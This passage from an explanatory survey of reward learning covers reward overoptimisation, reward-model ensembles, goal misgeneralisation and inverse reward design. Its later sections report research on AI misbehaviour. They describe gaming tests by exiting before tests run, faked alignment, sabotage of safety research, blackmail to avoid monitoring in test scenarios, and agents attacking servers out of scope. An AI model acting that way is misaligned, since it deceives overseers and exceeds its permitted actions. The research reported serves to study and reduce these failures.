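Because the gold model is the standard, the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from it, but not how far the gold model itself departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. A real project faces both gaps, because human evaluators can be fooled, as they were by the simulated robot hand, and a gold model trained on their choices would not reveal the mistake.

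The simulated preferences were also unusually consistent. The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the winner, while people contradict each other and themselves. The gold model and the learned reward model also came from the same family, so they could share weaknesses. If a policy found answers that both overrated, the experiment would record an improvement. The researchers say their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

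*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites anecdotal reports of overoptimisation in several projects with human evaluators, including the one on Reddit summaries. Gao and colleagues had also seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. These observations support the general shape of the curves, but not the particular formulas.

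### Accuracy and the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-back comparisons. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but optimisation depends mainly on how the reward model orders the answers at the top. Imagine two reward models that each rank 1,000 answers:

| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Answer chosen by best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the worst answer first and the rest in perfect order | 99.8% | The worst |
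| Orders the top 100 perfectly and the other 900 at random | about 60% | The best |

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much this matters in practice. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of a gold model and a proxy. For each combination, the researchers trained one policy on the proxy and another on the gold model, and compared how much each improved:

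ratio = gain in gold score from training on the proxy / gain from training on the gold model

If training on the gold model raises the gold score by 2 and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that both ranked the proxies in exactly the same order. The researchers call this correlation weak. Accuracy can identify bad reward models, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two good ones, because proxies with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

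Which test comparisons best predicted the outcome depended on the optimisation method. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the test paired middling answers with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further, it was most predictive when the test paired very good answers with middling ones. Taking the test answers from the model being trained did not consistently improve the predictions. Wen and colleagues recommend including more answers to each prompt, which improved the predictions even when the total number of labels stayed the same.

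The ten reward models differed only in how many of their labels were wrong, so the study may not represent models that differ in size or data. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Frick and colleagues, which compared several measures of a reward model and found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted the results of RLHF. Both findings can be true, since the best available predictor may still fail to predict much of the outcome.

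### KL penalties in practice

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

This evidence suggests that developers who set the strength of the penalty are guessing where the true value will peak, because they can't see the peak without fresh human judgements. Choosing a strong penalty to be cautious can limit how much the policy improves. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and at that strength the policy improved much less.

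### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways to combine the scores. Suppose the five models give these scores to two answers:

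| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |

One model's enthusiasm is enough for B to win on the mean, but A wins by either of the more cautious rules.

A 7-billion-parameter gold model again took the place of people, and the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules avoided overoptimisation, but taking the mean did not. The final gold score was up to about 75 percent higher than with a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, which searches more widely, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance, whereas with a single reward model the penalty had to be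 20 times as large.

An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error remains after averaging. If each of J reward models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

At a correlation of 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance to 60 percent of its original value, and a hundred reduce it to 50.5 percent. Adding more models cannot reduce it below 50 percent, the level two independent models would reach.

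Disagreement between the models in an ensemble does not reveal errors they all share. Suppose every model adds a point for bullet lists. The scores would be the same if bullet lists did make answers a point better, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which was true. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that developers need an outside check on quality, such as a program that verifies answers. A single stronger reward model is an imperfect check, because its errors look the same as errors shared by the whole ensemble.

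They also limit how much a search can lose by trusting an ensemble. If the system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the expected loss compared with the truly best of them is at most

2 × √(2v × ln K)

where v measures the spread of the ensemble's average error. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 41 percent. But the proof assumes light-tailed errors, so it excludes the catastrophic case. It also needs the errors to stay light-tailed as the search adapts to earlier scores, which is hard to guarantee for a policy that learns from them.

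Afrin and Shihab describe a 2023 study in which Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of real reward models. The ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members already differed before training on human preferences than when they differed only during it. Even then, the members shared some faults that policies could exploit.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) tested how well disagreement among the members of an ensemble flags the ensemble's mistakes. As judged by a simulated oracle, the ensemble was wrong on 24 percent of about 37,600 comparisons, and on 41 percent of the tenth with the most disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but that tenth contained only about one in six of the mistakes.

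### Fresh labels on the policy's own answers

In iterated training, developers collect new comparisons between the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and optimise the policy again. This brings the reward model's training data closer to the answers it has to score. The new comparisons can also correct errors that the whole ensemble shares, if the evaluators notice them.

Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the coefficients stay the same in each round, then the final gold score rises by

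c × d × ln k

compared with a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Iteration leaves the loss from independent noise, which affects a, unchanged.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the procedure for four rounds, again using a gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and with most methods the gains levelled off after the third. A small amount remained after the fourth round in every variant they tried.

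Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round's policy from the original model was the most reliable approach, although it discards the progress of earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had overoptimised early on.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can even make matters worse. The policy's answers determine what the reward model learns next, but ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers then dominate the next round of data. A reward model too simple to represent what people want may fit the new data in a way that reinforces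 the error. In small simulations, this collapse was especially likely when the reward model had too little capacity.

Their remedy adds a term to the reward that accounts for how an answer would change the reward model when it is next retrained. This term lowers the reward for overrated answers, because new labels on them would reduce their future scores. Gauthier and colleagues report that a practical approximation prevented collapse in simulations and, with a language model of about a billion parameters, gave better answers than standard iterated training. The theory assumes that a single reward model fits each dataset best and that training finds it, which is not generally true of neural networks.

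The two studies are compatible, even though the reward model in Gauthier and colleagues' mathematical model learns only from the current policy's answers and Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping old comparisons. Old comparisons may prevent the reward model from forgetting what was wrong with answers the policy no longer gives.

### Scalar scores and flexible preference models

Another proposal is to stop giving each answer a single score. A general preference model takes two answers and directly predicts which one people would choose, so it can represent circular preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes reward hacking to the lack of structure in single scores. Its method describes each answer along several dimensions of quality and standardises each dimension separately before combining them.

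Formenti and colleagues argue that flexibility can also make a model easier to exploit. Suppose people judge every pair among 100 answers 100 times, and a single score for each answer explains their choices. A model that learns these scores can estimate each one from that answer's comparisons with all 99 others, while a model that learns each pair separately has only the 100 judgements of that pair. With 95 percent confidence, the scoring model's predicted win rates are all within about 4 percentage points of the truth, compared with about 25 points for the pair-by-pair model. An optimiser could therefore find much larger errors to exploit in the pair-by-pair model.

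The example compares upper bounds on the error, and actual errors could be much smaller. It also favours scores by assuming that they fit people's preferences. If those preferences are circular, a scoring model gets them wrong however much data it has. The example also doesn't describe the method in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, which learns a description of each answer and so shares information between pairs. The argument is strongest against a model that doesn't share information this way and is trained on few judgements per pair.

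### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Developers who find that a reward model overrates something, such as headings, usually edit the reward model and train the policy again to see whether the edit worked. Wang and colleagues forecast the result before training. They take a sample of the current policy's answers, score them with the old and new reward models, and calculate

predicted change in a feature = κ × Cov(feature, change in score)

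The covariance measures whether an edit raises or lowers the scores of answers with more of the feature, relative to other answers to the same prompt. The constant κ depends on how much training follows. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write an answer with ten headings or one with none, and an edit takes 1 point off the score of the answer with headings. The covariance is −2.5, so with κ = 0.1 the average number of headings should fall from 5 to 4.75.

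To test the formula, the researchers made eight versions of a reward model that valued headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than the original did. They fixed their forecasts, then trained six policies against each version and against an unedited control, for 54 runs in all. They excluded two of the edits, under a rule set in advance, because too many answers reached the maximum length. For the other six, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which they were consistent across policies, and explained 82 percent of the size of the changes. A rival forecast based on how much the score falls when each feature is deleted from an answer explained 50 percent, mainly because it failed to predict changes in length.

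They also forecast which edits would narrow the gap between the proxy and a gold score from two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 training steps, the forecast ranking closely matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order of the artificial edits had reversed, while three realistic upgrades to the reward model had kept theirs. The forecast uses the answers a policy gives before training, and the policy had moved furthest from those answers in the runs where the order changed. Developers often judge an edit by a short run to save money, but in the reversed cases a short run would have led them to choose the wrong edit.

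## How the goals of the trained system can differ from the learned reward

A trained policy is a network that turns observations into actions, and it does not contain the reward. Deleting the reward model would not change what the policy does, and editing the reward model would change it only if someone then trained the policy again.

The reward is also computed only in situations that occur in training. If two ways of behaving earn the same reward in all of them, the training algorithm's inductive bias determines which one the policy learns. The policy can therefore behave badly in a new situation even if the reward model has no errors.

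### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game unrelated to the boat race CoinRunners. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall.

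The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Although the reward function was correct throughout, the agent had apparently learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward. An agent that got stuck would show a failure of capability instead. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, the CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on. Scoring bad behaviour with the original reward can therefore help a developer tell a misgeneralised goal from a flawed reward.

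To make "appears to optimise" precise, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is heading for some goal or that it follows fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. The path counts as goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward and is more probable under the first explanation. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. The method gave a path to the goal's former location a probability above 99.9 percent of being goal-directed, compared with about 7 percent for a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

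Both "move right" and "go to the wall" fitted the training levels, so the researchers made the wall permeable to test which rule the agent followed. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. But the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates expected future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on that estimate. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the reward, even though they were trained together on it.

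### How much variation helps

Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread across the rightmost 20 percent of each level. Their agent then collected coins wherever they were placed.

A little variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they spread the cheese over a wider region, the agent became better at finding it elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The variation also has to separate the intended goal from the substitute. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level. A developer who has not thought of the substitute may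 not know what to vary.

An agent can also learn to pursue a substitute that matches the reward only imperfectly. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it came across them more often than rewards.

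### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. Twelve agents each learned to reach one object. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent on a second object, chosen from eight. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

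In the test, each agent faced two objects at once. The researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent through 100 mazes per pair. The agents chose fairly consistently, although training had not rewarded any particular choice between two such objects. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to three quarters of the pairs, which gave each object a single score. For 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. That figure excludes near-ties and is an average over almost 300 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

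Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects. Of all the shapes and colours, crosses influenced the choices most and black, the colour of the maze walls, influenced them least. But an agent trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red objects. Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. The dominant feature therefore seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours.

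Agents trained first on one object and then on another also kept valuing the features of the first, even when the second shared none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young account for these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's goals with 10 numbers instead of the 4.8 million in the agent's network. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. To make a prediction, the method simulates training on only these 10 numbers. Each stage of training raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed target, and the method divides the increase between the object's colour and shape according to how readily the agent learns each one.

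Suppose the target is 3, all values start at 0, and the agent learns "cross" twice as readily as "red" or "diamond". (The numbers are invented, and the full method also lets training on one feature change the value of others.)

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 1 |

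In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 1.5 each. A red cross is therefore already worth 1.5 when the second stage begins, so that stage adds only 1.5 more, and two thirds of this goes to "cross". The agent then prefers a blue diamond to a blue cross, although it trained on a cross most recently. If it trains on the same two objects in the opposite order, it prefers the cross.

The method uses one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.15 from the agents' real choices, compared with 0.37 for random guessing and 0.20 for a version that considered only the last training goal. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices reached 0.09, the lowest any method of this kind could reach. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

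### From mazes to language models

The maze experiments show that a correct reward can be consistent with more than one goal, and that earlier training can influence which goal an agent acquires. The agents' particular preferences probably do not carry over to language models. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of image-processing network they used. They tested only one such network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and they trained each agent once. Their agents also started from random weights, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of text before reward training begins. The model may already represent the intended goal, and a user can describe that goal in words. Also, no one can list all of a language model's possible goals as combinations of ten features.

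In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a closer counterpart to CoinRun. They rewarded language models for correct answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions, but in training the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models with the correct answer in a random position. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the same reward led to different policies in different models.

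Some models could still solve the problems but did not choose the answer they had reached. According to a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option in 66 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent after training with shuffled answers. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, gave 19 percent instead of 66.

The habit of choosing A also affected other questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for 77 percent of questions on subjects such as biology and logic, compared with 27 percent after training with shuffled answers. On one question about a moral choice, it chose the harmful option 84 percent of the time when that option was A and never when it was B, because it had learned to prefer a position rather than harm. Further training with shuffled answers removed the habit from some models but only reduced it in others.

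### When exploiting a reward spreads

A model that learns to exploit a flawed reward may also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues reported it in *School of Reward Hacks*, after training models on examples of exploiting the grading of harmless tasks, such as writing a thank-you note that earns points for words like "grateful".

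In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks with checks the models could exploit. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models then pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as exiting the program before any test ran. They then tested the model in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could blackmail someone to avoid being monitored and another where it could frame a colleague. Misconduct increased in the runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in the runs where it never did. It also stayed low when the researchers fixed the flaws that made cheating possible.

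An instruction during training could keep cheating from leading to other misbehavior. When the prompt included the statement "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as rarely as models that had never cheated. This technique, called inoculation prompting, had also worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in another replication in 2026.

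Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea before training, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended that view when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents alone had already raised one of the measures somewhat. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what else it will learn when that behaviour is rewarded.

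Learning to cheat on training tasks does not always lead to extreme misconduct elsewhere. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on exploitable programming tasks. Its rate of cheating on one set of new problems rose from 3 to 38 percent, but extreme misconduct elsewhere stayed near zero, and harmful actions in a simulated workplace became only slightly more common. Llama had ended up cheating almost every time, which might explain some of the difference in results, but the models, tasks and tests also differed.

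Khursheed and colleagues first trained other copies of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat at programming, though they exploited the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks about half as often as the copy without a constitution. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The constitution slowed the models in learning to answer these requests but did not stop them. The models with a constitution reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", before giving 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the model without one.

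Tests may miss misconduct that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful. In another experiment, they trained models on a mixture of code containing security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 1 percent of answers to standard questions were harmful. But with only 20 percent insecure code, 22 percent of answers were harmful when the prompt asked for them in the form of code.

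Inoculation prompting and further training on good conversations both reduced this conditional misconduct, but neither fully removed it. These experiments mostly trained models to copy bad examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers, may leave less of the misconduct, since the researchers found less after inoculation prompting when the model itself had written the training examples.

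### The case that assistants mostly generalise as intended

Barnett observes that language models generally do what users mean. This supports a more favourable reading, that the training of current assistants mostly generalises as intended and these experiments show what happens when researchers try to make it fail. Mishra and colleagues put every correct answer under the same letter, and Jose and Stastny wrote tests that no honest program could pass. Ordinary training data are more varied, and in CoinRun a little variation helped a great deal.

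Training a model to behave well can also improve its behaviour outside the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They compared this model with one trained for the same amount on the usual data alone. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, and it scored 9 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on 3.

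In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, since training on a narrow kind of good behaviour led to better behaviour elsewhere. In another test, a model trained on the beneficial traits kept more of its good behaviour than the comparison model after the researchers trained both to give unsafe medical advice.

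The results come from the developer's own models, and some of the tests are not public. The developer also deliberately rewarded good conduct, so the results do not show that ordinary rewards produce it. Even after the health training, a score of 0.40 still reflects a lot of cheating. Because the tests measure behaviour, they cannot distinguish a model that cares about people's values from one that only understands them.

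Good average behavior also doesn't rule out rare but serious failures. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's trained character could be one factor in recent incidents. In one of these, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. An assistant could do what its users intend in almost every conversation and still fail in this way during a long task with little supervision.

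## Keeping several candidate rewards and asking the human

Most of the methods described so far choose one reward function from the many that fit the data, then optimise it as though it were certainly right. A system could instead keep several candidates, each with a probability, and ask a person when the candidates disagree about something important.

Suppose three candidates remain when a system considers an action, and doing nothing is worth 0 under all of them:

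| Candidate | Probability | Score for the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −100 |

A system that uses only the most probable candidate acts, because it expects to gain 1. The average over all three is 0.5 + 0.45 − 5 = −4.05, so a system that goes by the average does nothing. If the system can ask a person, at a cost of 0.1, whether the third candidate is right, it can act when the answer is no and do nothing when it is yes. The expected result is then

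0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.85

### A probability for each reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate such probabilities from demonstrations. The designer first gives every reward R a prior probability P(R). If the person took action aᵢ in state sᵢ, for each recorded step i, then

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(α Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) / Zᵢ]

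The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π multiplies the terms for all the steps. Q* is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally under R. Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1, and α is the assumed rationality, like b in the park example.

Suppose two candidate rewards for the person in the park are equally probable. Under the first, the path is better by 2.2, so the person takes it 90 percent of the time. Under the second, the routes are equally good, so the person takes each half the time. Each walk along the path multiplies the odds of the first candidate by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each walk across the lawn multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Three walks along the path raise the first candidate's probability from 50 to 85 percent, and one walk across the lawn then lowers it to 54 percent.

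The prior can include what the designer already knows, for example that most states have a reward close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case that returns only the most probable reward under one such prior. There are usually too many rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk that spends more time on probable rewards. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's and led to better policies.

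They also prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward. If a system will learn nothing more and its designer cares only about the average result, it could therefore replace the distribution over rewards with its average. Keeping the distribution helps if the system can ask questions, or if the designer wants a more cautious policy.

### Choosing a question

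A question is worth the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without asking. The most informative question is not always the most valuable. In the opening example, the system could ask about the first candidate or the third:

| Question | Information gained | Value before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Is candidate 1 right? | 1 bit | 0.50 |
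| Is candidate 3 right? | 0.29 bits | 0.95 |

The first question splits the probability evenly, so it gives as much information as a yes-or-no question can. But if the answer is no, candidate 3 has a probability of 10 percent and the action is still too risky, so the system acts only half the time. The second question usually gets the expected answer, but that answer determines what the system should do.

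This idea predates language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for interactive software, which include using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering its drawbacks. It also describes a system that ranked possible questions about StackExchange posts by how informative the answers were likely to be. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the calculation to language-model agents. It accounts for the user's effort in reading a question and writing an answer, and for the harm from the wrong help.

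Rough measures of how informative a question will be can fail. Christiano and colleagues showed evaluators the pairs of clips on which their reward networks disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Language models already ask some useful questions without such a calculation. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions to place a piece, and some of the instructions were ambiguous. GPT-5 asked for clarification far more often than the other models. Nearly all the questions named the piece that could be confused with another, and fewer than 1 percent were vague hedges. The three models whose estimates were examined asked more often when those estimates were more spread out between the pieces, but this signal was too weak to trigger questions reliably.

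### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same reasoning to rewards that a designer writes by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as its definition. A designer usually has particular training environments in mind, so they assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

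where the true return is what the designer would really get from a robot that optimises the written reward in the training environment. The coefficient β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

In one example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, and the training map has none. The robot would behave the same way on that map whatever reward she gave lava, so the reward she wrote is not evidence of how she feels about it.

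Suppose crossing a lava square would save the robot 0.4 in travel penalties, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava rewards of −10, 0 and +10. The average lava reward is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the shortcut. The researchers' robot plans for the worst candidate, −10, so it goes around the lava.

They tested this in simulation, with lava covering 5 percent of the test map. When each type of ground had its own indicator, their robot reliably avoided the lava, while one that followed the written reward literally often crossed it. They then replaced the indicators with 50 raw measurements of each square. Their robot still avoided lava well when the written reward was a formula fitted to those measurements. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava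 as target, which misled the literal robot. The researchers' robot had to infer the reward from behaviour planned using those labels instead of the raw measurements, which made the inference harder.

The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about some squares in the test. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward should have used, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

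A robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designer sets the value of the starting state to 0 under every candidate, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If the designer sets one of two actions to 0, the robot chooses that action unless the other is better under every candidate. Which action counts as cautious therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a baseline as one of several ways to plan cautiously.

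Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing badly specified rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer choose between reward functions. The original experiments simulated the designer's choices, so they do not show how well the formula describes the mistakes of real designers.

### Averaging over every reward that fits

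In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prefer to average over the rewards that fit the demonstrations when facing a new environment where nobody can supply more information. Choosing one of these rewards arbitrarily is too optimistic, and minimising the worst possible loss can be too cautious and hard to compute.

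The average depends on the prior, and a prior that seems neutral may not be. Suppose every reward with values between −1 and 1 is equally probable. Some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards than others, so this prior makes some demonstrations more probable before anyone has given one. Lazzati and Metelli construct a prior without this bias. For a person who maximises return plus a bonus for varied choices, the resulting average, or centroid, has a simple form, up to its scale and an added constant:

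R(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is how often the person takes action a in state s. In the park, the path gets ln 0.9 = −0.11 and the lawn gets ln 0.1 = −2.30, which gives the same gap of 2.2 as before. In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward, if the behavioural model is right.

The centroid reward may not be optimal in other environments. At the junction from the discussion of identifiability, the person took action a 60 percent of the time and action d 40 percent, so the centroid gives them rewards of −0.51 and −0.92. If the environment changes so that a leads to a dead end, d becomes the better action, but the centroid still favours a because it rewards the robot for repeating what the person did.

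When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction controls in simulations on 10-by-10 grids, their policies still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions in the same squares. Averaging the candidate rewards avoids choosing one arbitrarily, but it cannot add information about why the person acted as they did.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person and the robot as two players in a game, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both therefore benefit when the robot learns about the reward, which gives the person a reason to teach the robot. By contrast, the methods above mostly fix the person's behaviour in advance.

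Suppose a person is cooking with a robot's help, and both soup and pasta start with a pot of water. A person cooking alone might fill the pot first. With a robot watching, it could be better to get out the pasta first. This takes a few seconds longer but lets the robot start on the right sauce. The paper proves more generally that acting as one optimally would alone can be a poor strategy in such a game. It also shows that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a single decision-maker's planning problem with hidden information.

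Such problems are still hard to solve, and earlier experiments usually had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and incorrectly placing or removing one loses 1.

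Ordinary reinforcement learning produced assistants that built little or nothing, probably because most early attempts to help were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One output of its network estimates which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search then uses these estimates to compare sequences of actions.

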